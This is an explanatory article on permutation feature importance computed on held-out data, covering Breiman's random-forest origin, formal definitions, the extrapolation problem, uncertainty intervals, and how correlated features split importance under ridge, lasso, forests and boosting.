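# Permutation feature importance on held-out data, and how clustering correlated features changes the ranking

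## What permutation importance measures

Permutation feature importance measures how much a predictive model depends on each of its inputs. An analyst takes data not used to train the model, shuffles the values of one input across rows, and records how much worse the predictions become. If the error increases, the model relied on that input. The method is popular for ranking inputs because it works with any kind of model and needs no retraining. The ranking is hard to interpret when inputs are correlated, so analysts often group correlated inputs with a clustering algorithm and rank the groups, or one member of each.

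### Data, models and loss

Suppose each row of a table describes one past house sale. The price is the target, the quantity to predict, usually written $Y$. Floor area, number of rooms and neighbourhood are features, written $X_1$ to $X_p$. A model is a function $f$ that predicts the target from a row's features, and training searches for an $f$ whose predictions come close to the known targets. A loss function $L$ measures the error of a single prediction. For prices, the usual choice is the squared error, $(Y - f(X))^2$. For a yes-or-no target, the loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the misclassification rate.

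A flexible enough model can drive its loss on the training rows close to zero by fitting coincidences in them, such as the high price of the one house with a green door. This is overfitting, and it shows up as a much higher loss on new cases. Analysts therefore keep some labelled rows, called held-out data, out of training and measure the loss there. According to *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, importance scores computed on held-out rows highlight the features that help a model generalise, while a feature that matters only on the training rows may be a source of overfitting.

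Everything later also depends on correlation. Pearson's coefficient is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1 and equals −1 or 1 only when the points lie exactly on a straight line. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's coefficient computed on ranks, so it equals 1 whenever one variable always rises with the other, even if the relation is curved. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 paired with 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, Spearman's coefficient is 1 and Pearson's is about 0.76. Both can be zero for a U-shaped relation, so a correlation of zero does not prove that two variables are independent.

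### Breiman's proposal

The shuffling idea comes from *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001), which introduced the model of that name. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sends a row through a chain of tests (is the floor area above 90 square metres? is the house in the centre?) and predicts from the training rows that followed the same path. The trees then vote, or the forest averages their outputs if the target is a number. Two sources of randomness keep the trees from all making the same mistakes. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample, a set of rows drawn at random with replacement from the training data, and at each split the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen features. About a third of the rows are left out of any one tree's sample. These out-of-bag rows serve as held-out data for that tree, without the need to set aside a separate set.

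Breiman measured a feature's importance in a random forest using each tree's out-of-bag rows, the training rows not used to grow that tree. After growing a tree, he shuffled the feature's values among its out-of-bag rows, ran those rows down the tree and stored the resulting votes. Once the forest was complete, he compared the majority vote for each row with its true class. The feature's score was the percentage increase in misclassification over the out-of-bag rate with all features intact.

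When a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues, shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. In this case, the feature with the high importance score was enough by itself, since a forest trained only on that issue had a test error of 4.3%, about as good as one trained on all 16.

In a diabetes dataset with 768 rows and eight features, feature 2 had by far the highest permutation importance, followed by features 8 and 6. Breiman then retrained on feature 2 alone and got an error of 29.7%, against 23.1% with all eight. Adding feature 8 reduced the error only to 29.4%, whereas adding the lower-ranked feature 6 reduced it to 26.4%. He explained that feature 8 carries some of the same information as feature 2. He gave the example of two identical features. A forest picks each about equally often, so shuffling either one raises the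 error by the same amount, but once one of them is in the model, the other adds nothing. Breiman, who called his approach "only a beginning", thus showed the problem with correlated features in the same paper that proposed the score.

### The definition

Breiman described a procedure. The quantity it estimates, in the general form that Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, give for any model and loss, is

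$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X_1, \ldots, \tilde{X}_j, \ldots, X_p)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(Y, f(X)\big)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the whole population of cases, and $\tilde{X}_j$ is an independent copy of feature $j$, with the same distribution as $X_j$ but no information about the target or any other feature. Shuffling a column imitates such a copy because it keeps the column's values but assigns them to rows at random. The model $f$ is the same in both terms. The number of shuffles and the loss are estimation choices that don't change the definition.

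Suppose there is one feature and $Y = aX + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent of $X$. Suppose also that the model has learned the relation exactly, so $f(X) = aX$. Under squared error, the ordinary loss is $\sigma^2$. Replacing $X$ with the copy $\tilde{X}$ changes the error to $a(X - \tilde{X}) + \varepsilon$. Because $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ are independent with equal variance, the loss becomes $2a^2\mathrm{Var}(X) + \sigma^2$. The importance is therefore $2a^2\mathrm{Var}(X)$, which grows with the magnitude of $a$ and the variance of $X$.

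A model with no access to $X$ would do best to predict the mean of $Y$ every time, and its loss would exceed $\sigma^2$ by only $a^2\mathrm{Var}(X)$. Shuffling $X$ adds twice as much loss because the model still bases its predictions on $X$, whose values are now wrong. So even in this simplest case, a permutation score differs from the increase in loss from doing without the feature.

Breiman's version belonged to forests, because it shuffled the inputs of each tree separately. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, shuffle the inputs of the model as a whole, and this makes the measure usable for anything that returns predictions. They call it model reliance, a name they prefer to "importance" because it makes plain that the subject is the model. Their definition starts from two independent cases, $a$ and $b$, and takes the feature of interest from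 case $a$ and everything else, target included, from case $b$. The expected loss on such a spliced case is $e_{\text{switch}}$, the expected loss on ordinary cases is $e_{\text{orig}}$, and model reliance is the ratio

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}.$$

A value of 2 means that the loss doubles when the feature is scrambled, and a value of 1 means no reliance. Values below 1 are possible, for instance when a model treats a feature as positively related to the target although the true relation is negative, but a better model could usually replace such a model. Fisher and colleagues note that the difference $e_{\text{switch}} - e_{\text{orig}}$, which is the permutation importance defined above, would also work. For a single model, the ratio and the difference rank features identically because $e_{\text{orig}}$ is the same for every feature. They also ask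 how much reliance varies among models that predict about equally well, which affects whether a ranking is stable.

### Shuffling breaks two links

Shuffling a feature is meant to break its link to the target, but it also breaks the feature's links to the other features, as Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013) note in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*. In the house data, shuffling the number of rooms gives some one-room flats nine rooms without changing their floor area. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives a more extreme example: if a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status makes the analyst evaluate the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model then has to extrapolate, which means predicting for combinations of feature values that hardly occur in its training data.

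Permuting a feature breaks its link to the other features as well as to the target. If the features are correlated, this creates rows that could not occur, so the score mixes the loss of information about the target with the model's behavior on those rows. Most of the difficulties with permutation importance come from this mixing, which does not arise when the features are independent.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a feature unrelated to the target has positive permutation importance. The target $Y$ and the feature $X_1$ are independent standard normal variables, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, and the model is $f(X) = X_1 - X_2$. On the original data the two features cancel, so the prediction is always zero and the expected squared error is 1. Shuffling $X_1$ breaks the cancellation and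 raises the expected squared error to 3, which gives $X_1$ an importance of 2.

When $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact duplicates, every model of the form $c(X_1 - X_2)$ gives the same predictions on real rows, whatever the constant $c$. By the same calculation, its importance score is $2c^2$, so the training data cannot determine the score. Real features are rarely exact duplicates, and training methods tend to favour small coefficients, both of which limit the problem. But when features are strongly correlated, the data still provide little information about how the model should behave on rows where the features disagree, which are the rows that shuffling produces.

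### Three questions behind the word "important"

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on a feature, such as floor area in a model that predicts house prices. Someone who asks how important floor area is may instead want to know what it adds once the other features are known, or whether a larger floor area causes a higher price. Permutation importance can also match the answers to those questions, but only under conditions that tend not to hold when features are correlated.

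Permutation importance measures how much one fitted model relies on a feature. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the score does not reflect a feature's intrinsic predictive value, and a feature with a low score in a bad model could be very important in a good one. For this reason, *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), a paper on an R package for importance measures, distinguishes three objects of study: a single fitted model, the learning algorithm that produces such models from samples of a given size, and the true relation between features and target. Permutation importance computed on a single trained model describes only the first. Suppose that $Y$ equals $X_1$ and that $X_2$ is $X_1$ with a little noise added. A model that uses only $X_1$ gives $X_2$ a score of zero. A model that uses only $X_2$ predicts almost as well and gives $X_1$ a score of zero, and both scores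 accurately describe the models they came from.

A model can also rely on a feature that is uninformative by itself. Ewald and colleagues describe two independent coin flips and a target that is 1 exactly when the flips differ. Neither flip alone helps predict the target, but a model that uses both is always correct, and shuffling one of them reduces its accuracy to chance.

Permutation importance does not measure what a feature adds beyond the others. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) uses house prices to show why the choice of measure depends on the reader's purpose. The number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information, so a reader interested in unique contributions would want both scored lower, and the neighbourhood, which adds new information, scored higher. A reader who only cares which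 features are useful for prediction may not want this adjustment. At minimum, Reyero Lobo and colleagues require any importance measure to be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the target given all the others. Permutation importance fails this test on Breiman's identical pair, since both features score well even though each is redundant given the other.

Two other measures directly assess a feature's unique contribution. Refitting importance removes the feature, retrains the model and records the rise in loss. For a single feature, it is also called leave one covariate out (LOCO). Fisher and colleagues call this comparison "algorithm reliance" because it involves two models and doesn't describe either one individually. Conditional permutation importance keeps the same model and replaces the feature's values with ones that fit the other features in the same row. Fisher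 and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotion at work from age and accumulated wealth. The conditional measure for wealth shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't provide.

The choice between these measures changes results in practice. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rental data with 12 features, then ranked the features by permutation importance and by LOCO. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records were in the top six on both lists, but in different orders. Both lists are correct because the two methods measure different things. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with a panel of biomarkers, who may know which markers are associated with a disease but not whether a given marker is worth measuring when the others are already available.

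Permutation importance does not measure causal effects. Shuffling is an intervention, as Fisher and colleagues observe, but it changes the data that enter the model, and its effect is on the model's accuracy. A causal claim about house prices concerns what would happen if someone built an extension. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) argues against causal readings of importance in general, because a good predictive model will use the effects of a target as readily as its causes. In an example from *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026), a personnel variable had substantial importance in models of energy despite having no causal link to energy. Personnel was confounded with size and so correlated strongly with the target. When the models followed the known causal graph,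 personnel no longer appeared in the explanation.

There is a special case in which the score does carry causal information. Let the feature be a treatment $T$ that each person either receives or does not, and let $C$ stand for the remaining features. Suppose that the model equals the true conditional average of $Y$, that people with the same $C$ receive the treatment as if at random, and that both options occur at every value of $C$. Fisher and colleagues prove a formula for model reliance under these assumptions and squared error. Rewritten as a difference in loss, it is

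$$\mathrm{PI}_T = \mathrm{Var}(T) \sum_{t \in \{0,1\}} \Big( \mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid T = t]^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{CATE}(C) \mid T = t\big) \Big),$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are a person's outcomes with and without treatment and $\mathrm{CATE}(C)$ is the average effect among people who share the same $C$. The score is large if the treatment has a large average effect, and also if it helps some groups and harms others so that the average is zero. It vanishes if everybody receives the treatment, however well the treatment works, because shuffling a constant column changes nothing.

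## Computing permutation importance on held-out data

The calculation needs a trained model, a table of held-out rows with known targets, and a loss. It goes as follows:

1. Predict the target for every held-out row and average the losses. This is the baseline.
2. Shuffle one feature's column across the rows, leaving the target and all other columns in place.
3. Predict again with the same model and average the losses.
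4. Subtract the baseline from the new average.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh shuffles and average the differences. This is the feature's score.
6. Restore the column and go on to the next feature.

The scikit-learn user guide outlines the same steps, but it uses measures such as accuracy, where higher is better, so it subtracts the shuffled result from the baseline. In both versions, a positive score means that shuffling made the predictions worse. With $p$ features, $K$ shuffles per feature and $n$ rows, the model makes $(Kp + 1)n$ predictions. For 20 features, 10 shuffles per feature and 1,000 rows, that is 201,000 predictions, which most models can make in seconds.

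### Four rows by hand

In this example, four held-out rows have $(x_1, x_2)$ equal to (1, 0), (2, 1), (3, 0) and (4, 1). The model $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$ predicts every target exactly, so the targets are 2, 5, 6 and 9 and the baseline loss is zero. The table shows one shuffle of each feature under squared error.

| Target | $x_1$ shuffled | Prediction | Squared error | $x_2$ shuffled | Prediction | Squared error |
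|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 1 |

These shuffles give $x_1$ a score of 4 and $x_2$ a score of 1, but the scores depend on the shuffle. Swapping only the first two values of $x_1$ gives 2, and reversing the whole column gives 20. Over all 24 possible orders, the average is 10 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, a factor of 20. The single shuffle in the table shows only a factor of 4, which is why analysts shuffle more than once.

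Some of the 24 orders leave a row with its own value, and such a row adds nothing to the score. On average this happens to one row per shuffle, whatever the size of the table. Fisher and colleagues avoid it by pairing every row with the feature value of every other row:

$$\hat{e}_{\text{switch}} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k \neq i} L\big(y_i, f(x_{k,j}, x_{i,-j})\big).$$

Here $x_{k,j}$ is the value of feature $j$ in row $k$, and $x_{i,-j}$ is the other features of row $i$. Leaving out a row's own value makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over samples equals the population value. In the example, the estimate is 13.3 for $x_1$ and 0.67 for $x_2$. The average over all shuffles is $(n-1)/n$ times this estimate, which is a quarter less with four rows and 0.1% less with 1,000. Since the factor is the same for every feature, it doesn't affect the ranking. A single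 shuffle is also unbiased if no row keeps its own value, as *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) points out.

Using all pairs requires 999,000 predictions per feature for 1,000 rows. For large samples, Fisher and colleagues suggest splitting the rows into two halves and exchanging the feature's values between them, which requires only 1,000 predictions. This estimate is unbiased too, but it depends on one pairing of the rows. In the four-row example, it gives 16 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The estimate for $x_2$ is 0 because both halves happen to contain the same values of $x_2$ in the same order.

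### How many shuffles

In the example, the scores from single shuffles of $x_1$ have a standard deviation of 5.8. Averaging $K$ independent shuffles divides this by $\sqrt{K}$, so 30 shuffles reduce it to about 1.1. The scikit-learn function uses five shuffles by default in the source code distributed by Debian, and the example in the user guide uses 30.

The number of shuffles matters little once there are enough rows. In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2023) tested this on simulated data, using the function that generated the target as the model so that training added no noise. They computed the scores 100 times for each combination of sample size and number of shuffles. The standard deviation of the scores fell as the number of rows grew but barely changed with the number of shuffles.

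One shuffle of a large table already averages over many random pairings, so further shuffles add little. Suppose that a normally distributed feature determines the target exactly and the model has learned the relation. In a large sample, even unlimited shuffles reduce the standard deviation of the importance estimate by only 18% compared with a single shuffle, and five shuffles bring it within 5% of that limit. Noise in the target makes extra shuffles somewhat more useful. After about ten shuffles, though, adding held-out rows will usually improve the estimate more than adding shuffles.

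### Training rows or held-out rows

If a feature is pure noise, independent of the target and of all other features, shuffling it doesn't change the distribution of held-out rows, so the expected loss stays the same. Its average importance on held-out data is therefore zero for any model, even one that uses it heavily.

This argument fails on training rows because the model has adapted to the particular values that occurred together there. In linear regression, for example, least squares gives a noise feature some coefficient $b$ that is rarely exactly zero. The feature's training score, averaged over all shuffles, is $2b^2s^2$, where $s^2$ is its variance in the training rows, so the score is positive whenever $b$ is not zero. With 200 training rows, 50 independent noise features and a target with a variance of 1, the training scores average about 0.013 per feature. They add up to 0.67,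 which looks like substantial importance even though the features carry no information about the target.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* describes an experiment of this kind with a more flexible model. The experiment used 20 features and a target, all generated independently of one another. The model was a set of boosted trees, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and it overfitted the small training set. On held-out rows, permutation importance showed all 20 features as irrelevant. SHAP importance, which measures how much each feature moves the predictions whether or not they are right, showed that the model was using a number of them.

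Overfitting also exaggerates the training scores of features that do matter. Dankers, in *PFI*, trained boosted trees to predict a yes-or-no target from four independent features with weights of 2, 3, 1 and 4. With a well-tuned model, the ratio of shuffled to baseline loss ranged from 1 to 2.4 on held-out rows and from 1.1 to 4 on training rows. When Dankers deliberately overfitted the model, the held-out scores hardly changed, but the training scores spread over a much wider range. This is partly because the score is a ratio, and overfitting shrinks the training loss in its denominator. The order of the four features stayed the same. But all four were relevant, so the experiment doesn't test whether training scores can rank a noise feature above a weak but real one.

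Dankers makes a case for training rows, arguing that they show which features the model has learned to use, whether or not those features help with new cases. mlr3book's *Model Interpretation*, a textbook chapter for users of the R package mlr3, recommends an independent test set because the score depends on generalisation performance. Fisher and colleagues prove a limit on the estimate's error that holds for all models in a class at once, so training rows can be used if the class is simple enough and the sample large enough. A regression with five features and 10,000 rows probably qualifies. For flexible models such as boosted trees or large forests, held-out rows are safer, and computing both sets of scores is worthwhile because a large gap between them is a sign of overfitting.

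Setting rows aside leaves fewer for training. Random forests avoid this by using out-of-bag rows. According to *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models* (2018), the original random forest importance measure applies the general estimator to each tree, using that tree's out-of-bag rows, and averages the results over the trees. This measure works only for models built on bootstrap samples, and it describes the errors of single trees, which are usually larger than the forest's.

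Cross-validation works with any model. The analyst divides the data into, say, five parts, trains five models, each without one of the parts, and computes each model's scores on the part left out of its training. Au and colleagues average the results over the models. Every row is held out once, but the analyst has to train five models, and the average does not describe any one of them. If a company already uses a particular model and has plenty of data, scoring that model on one large held-out set is simpler and more relevant, because the scores describe the model in use. With a few hundred rows, the scores from a single split may depend too much on which rows happened to be held out.

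### Choosing a loss and a scale

Shuffling a feature changes accuracy only if it changes a predicted class. Suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and shuffling a feature lowers this to 0.6. The predicted class is the same, so accuracy doesn't change. But the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

Rare outcomes make this worse. If 2% of patients have a disease and the model never gives anyone a probability above one half, its accuracy stays at 98% whichever feature the analyst shuffles. Every feature then has an importance of zero, even if the predicted probabilities separate sick and healthy patients well. The scikit-learn guide warns that the choice of metric can be critical when class sizes are this unequal.

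For numerical targets, the guide compares three metrics on a diabetes dataset. The model, a ridge regression (linear regression that penalises large coefficients), explains 35.6% of the variance in the held-out data ($R^2 = 0.356$). The guide lists only features whose average importance score over 30 shuffles is more than two standard deviations above zero.

| Feature | Fall in $R^2$ | Rise in squared error | Rise in percentage error |
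|---|---|---|---|
| s5 (a blood measurement) | 0.204 | 1,014 | 0.081 |
| Body mass index | 0.176 | 873 | 0.064 |
| Blood pressure | 0.088 | 439 | 0.029 |
| Sex | 0.056 | 277 | not listed |

The first two columns always agree because $R^2$ is 1 minus the squared error divided by the target's variance, so the scores differ only by a constant factor. Percentage error gives more weight to patients with low target values, and sex drops off the list under that metric. Both results are valid, so the metric should match the errors that matter where people use the model.

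The four scores in the $R^2$ column add up to 0.524, more than the full model's $R^2$ of 0.356. Permutation scores are therefore not shares of the explained variance, partly because wrong values worsen predictions more than missing ones do.

The analyst can report the rise in loss as a difference or as a ratio to the baseline loss, and for a single model both give the same ranking. A ratio has no units, so it can be compared across models, such as one that predicts prices in euros and one that predicts prices in yen. The difference is still the better default. The ratio is unreliable when the baseline loss is close to zero. In the four-row example the baseline loss is exactly zero, so the ratio is undefined, and the bounds that Fisher and colleagues prove for the ratio require a baseline loss safely above zero. When importance is averaged over several models, the two forms can also rank features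 differently, because ratios give more weight to models with a small baseline loss.

### Uncertainty about one fitted model

A score can change when the analyst shuffles again, tests on other rows, or trains the model on other data. Software often reports only the variation from shuffling. In the diabetes example, scikit-learn reports a score of 0.204 ± 0.050 for s5, where 0.204 is the mean over 30 shuffles and 0.050 is the standard deviation among them. The standard error of the mean is only about 0.009. Neither 0.050 nor 0.009 measures how much the score would change with a different set of held-out patients.

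Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, give an interval that takes the test rows into account. Let $d_i$ be the rise in loss on row $i$, averaged over the shuffles. The score is the mean of the $d_i$, and its interval is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PI}}_j \pm t \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(d_i - \widehat{\mathrm{PI}}_j\big)^2},$$

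where $t$ is the appropriate quantile of the t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The formula needs a loss for each row. This rules out metrics such as the area under the ROC curve, which depends on how the model orders the rows relative to one another.

The interval treats the replacement values as fresh draws from the feature's distribution. An ordinary shuffle takes them from the same held-out rows, so each row influences the score twice, through its own loss and through the value it passes to another row. The formula covers only the first influence. When the analyst averages over all shuffles of $x_2$ in the four-row example, every $d_i$ equals exactly 0.5, and the interval has zero width. Four rows are an extreme case, but the omission doesn't disappear in large samples. A bootstrap covers both influences by drawing held-out rows with replacement and recomputing the entire score,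 a few hundred times, without retraining the model.

The difference between two features' scores can be clear even if their separate intervals overlap, because the scores come from the same rows and tend to move together. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore test every pair of features on the row-by-row differences, correct for the number of tests, and convert the results into an interval for each feature's rank. In their example, which uses SHAP values for seven features and 50 rows of bicycle rental data, hour ranked first and year second with a joint confidence of 90% across all the rank intervals. Temperature could be third or fourth, working day anywhere from third to fifth, and month fourth or fifth. The method can fail when a few rows with extreme values dominate the averages. In one simulation with such rows, intervals that used Holm's correction for the number of tests covered all the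 true ranks at once in at most 8% of runs. With a correction based on the bootstrap, the share fell from 63% with 100 rows to 14% with 3,000.

### Uncertainty about the learning procedure

All of these intervals hold the model fixed, which is appropriate for auditing a model that a bank already uses to grant loans. A researcher who wants to know which features matter for predicting heart disease must also account for the fact that another sample of patients would have produced another model. Burk and colleagues describe the object of study in this case as the learning algorithm. Molnar and colleagues call the corresponding quantity learner importance, which is the average permutation importance over all the models that the algorithm might produce.

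To estimate it, the analyst repeatedly splits the data into training and test rows, trains a model on each training set, computes the scores on the matching test rows and averages them. The usual standard error of such an average is too small, since the training sets share many rows and the models are therefore more alike than models from independent samples. Molnar and colleagues adopt a correction that Nadeau and Bengio developed for comparing prediction errors. With $m$ refits, and with $S^2$ as the variance of the $m$ scores, the estimated variance of the average is

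$$\left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right) S^2.$$

The interval uses the t-distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With 15 refits and 63.2% of the rows in each training set, the correction makes the interval about three times as wide. The second term in the brackets doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, because retraining on the same data doesn't add information.

Molnar and colleagues tested the intervals on simulated data, repeating each experiment 10,000 times with 15 refits. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true learner importance for a dataset of 1,000 rows whose target was $x_1 - x_2$ plus noise. The bootstrap draws training rows with replacement, and subsampling draws them without replacement.

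| Model | Bootstrap, uncorrected | Bootstrap, corrected | Subsampling, uncorrected | Subsampling, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 25% | 68% | 21% | 60% |
| Random forest | 42% | 90% | 38% | 86% |
| Decision tree | 42% | 90% | 34% | 81% |

When each refit used fresh data, the uncorrected intervals had the intended coverage of about 95%, so their failure comes from reusing data. The correction helps a great deal but is still rough, especially for linear regression. It assumes that the similarity of two models depends only on how many training rows they share, which Molnar and colleagues concede is usually wrong.

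They recommend about 15 refits. Below ten, the intervals are very wide, and above 20, they hardly narrow while their coverage gets worse. Burk and colleagues cite a newer recommendation of 25 subsamples, with 90% of the rows used for training. The bootstrap gives more conservative intervals, but if the analyst tunes the model, copies of the same row can end up on both sides of an internal split, which makes overfitted settings look good.

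A narrow interval for learner importance can still be far from the features' importance in the best possible predictor. If the algorithm can't represent the true relation, every refit makes the same mistake and the interval doesn't show it. For researchers who care about the true relation, *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) argues for combining the refitted models into one ensemble and scoring that, instead of averaging the models' separate scores. In its analysis of permutation importance, the model's excess loss appears in both terms of the difference and cancels. The remaining error is proportional to the gap between the model and the best predictor, so a better model gives a more accurate score. This result assumes every combination of values produced by shuffling can occur in the population.

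A test of whether a feature matters at all compares its score with scores that arise by chance. Ewald and colleagues describe a method called PIMP, which repeatedly shuffles the target instead of a feature, retrains the model and computes the scores. The features keep their relations to one another but can no longer predict the target, so the results show how large a score can get without any real signal. Testing many features also requires a correction for the number of tests, because two or three of every 50 irrelevant features can be expected to pass at the 5% level by chance. Burk and colleagues suggest controlling the chance of even one false finding in confirmatory work, and the expected share of findings that are false in exploratory work.

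### Negative scores and poor models

A negative score means that shuffling the feature improved the predictions, usually by chance. An irrelevant feature has an expected held-out score of zero, so its estimate will often fall slightly below zero. Analysts should keep these negative values, because replacing them with zero before averaging over refits would give irrelevant features a positive average, and taking absolute values would make that average even larger.

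A score well below zero, relative to its interval, suggests that the model has learned something false. Take the earlier one-feature example, $Y = aX + \varepsilon$, but let the model predict $bX$ instead of $aX$. Under squared error, the permutation importance is

$$\mathrm{PI} = 2ab\,\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

If $b = a$, this is the score of the exact model. If $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs, the score is negative, because the model shifts its predictions in the wrong direction and random values produce smaller errors than the real ones. This can happen if the training sample was small, or if the relation has reversed since the analyst collected the training data.

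The same formula shows why a low score in a poor model is weak evidence about the feature. A strong penalty on coefficients might shrink $b$ to a tenth of $a$, and the importance then falls to a tenth, even though the relationship between $X$ and the target hasn't changed. A model of the wrong form can fail to use a feature at all. If the target depends on temperature in a symmetric U-shape, a linear model will give temperature a coefficient near zero and hence a score near zero, while a random forest trained on the same data might rank it first.

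For this reason, scikit-learn advises checking the model's performance on held-out data or by cross-validation before computing importance scores. The diabetes model passes that check with an $R^2$ of 0.356, which is well above chance. But it leaves almost two thirds of the variance unexplained, so a feature ranked near the bottom could still matter in a better model.

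## How correlated features divide importance between them

A feature can also score low in a model that predicts well if other features carry the same information. Breiman's identical pair was an example. How far the scores fall depends on how many features share the information and how the model divides its weight among them.

### Exact copies

Suppose a table of house sales lists each floor area in both square metres and square feet. After standardisation the two columns are identical. Let the price be $Y = aX + \varepsilon$, as in the earlier one-feature example, where the importance of $X$ was $2a^2\mathrm{Var}(X)$.

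With $m$ identical columns, a linear model can predict $a(w_1X_1 + \dots + w_mX_m)$ for any shares $w_1, \dots, w_m$ that add up to 1. All these models make the same predictions on real rows. Shuffling column $k$ changes the prediction by $aw_k(\tilde{X}_k - X_k)$, so its importance is

$$\mathrm{PI}_k = w_k^2 \cdot 2a^2\mathrm{Var}(X).$$

If the model spreads the weight equally, every share is $1/m$ and each copy gets $1/m^2$ of the original score, so the scores add up to $1/m$ of the original. With ten copies, each gets 1% and the sum is 10%. If the model uses only one copy, that copy gets the full score and the others get zero. As long as no share is negative, the sum is between $1/m$ of the original score and all of it. Shares of opposite sign can push scores above the original, as in the earlier model $X_1 - X_2$.

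When a model splits a coefficient of $a$ equally among four copies of a feature, an independent feature with the same variance ranks above all four once its coefficient exceeds $a/4$.

The missing importance doesn't go to any other feature. Shuffling one copy leaves the rest intact, so the prediction changes by only a fraction of what it would if the feature had no copies, and squaring the error makes that fraction smaller still. Under absolute error and without noise in the target, each of the $m$ copies would get $1/m$ of the original importance, and the scores would add up to the original. With noise, absolute error behaves much like squared error when the change in prediction is small, because the change makes some errors larger and others smaller.

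### Which learners spread weight and which concentrate it

Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared coefficients. Putting the whole coefficient $a$ on one copy costs $a^2$, while dividing it equally among $m$ copies costs only $a^2/m$, so ridge divides it equally. According to Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2010), in *Regularization Paths for Generalized Linear Models via Coordinate Descent*, each of $k$ identical features gets a coefficient $1/k$ as large as it would get alone. (Strictly, it is somewhat larger, because splitting the coefficient also reduces the penalty.)

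The lasso penalises the sum of absolute coefficients, so splitting a coefficient among identical copies of a feature changes neither the penalty nor the predictions (Kremers, 2024, *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*). The lasso solution is therefore not unique, and the one the analyst sees depends on the software's algorithm. The algorithm that Friedman and colleagues describe updates one coefficient at a time. If all coefficients start at zero, it gives the entire coefficient to whichever copy comes first in the table, because the remaining signal then no longer exceeds the penalty's threshold. Reordering the columns would reverse the copies' permutation ranking. When features are highly correlated but not identical, the lasso tends to pick one and ignore the rest. Adding even a small ridge penalty, as the elastic net does, removes the ambiguity.

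In a random forest, a feature often gets a split because a stronger feature correlated with it is not among the few candidates drawn for that split. Drawing fewer candidates therefore spreads importance more widely among correlated features. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, simulated twelve features, four of which had mutual correlations of 0.9. One of these four had a coefficient of zero in the equation that generated the target, but through its partners it had a correlation of 0.79 with the target. The forests used it more often than the uncorrelated features that also had zero coefficients. When they raised the number of candidates per split from three to eight, the correlated features competed more often for the same split, and the scores of the weaker ones fell relative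 to those of the stronger ones.

Importance can also spread to features that have no effect of their own. In a simulation in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), noise features had the highest average scores over 1,000 runs when some features were much more strongly correlated than others. When all correlations were equal, the features with real effects scored highest. The simulation used impurity importance, which adds up how much the splits on a feature improve a forest's fit to its training data, so the result shows how trees choose features but doesn't directly test permutation importance.

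For a forest, how much importance a duplicated feature loses also depends on how the analyst computes the score. If half of the trees use only one of two copies and the rest use only the other, shuffling one copy shifts the forest's average prediction half as far as shuffling a lone feature would, so each copy gets a quarter of the lone feature's score. The out-of-bag version scores each tree separately. Shuffling one copy then produces the full score in half of the trees and zero in the rest, so each copy gets half. Real trees often use both copies at different splits, which tends to lower the out-of-bag scores as well.

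Boosted trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it, tend to concentrate importance in one of several correlated features. According to the documentation of XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, once the trees have learned a relation from one of two identical features, there is nothing left to learn from the other, so one feature gets all the importance. But the documentation also notes that "reality is not always that simple". For example, each tree usually corrects only a small part of the remaining error, so the same signal is still useful to later trees, which may take it from the other copy.

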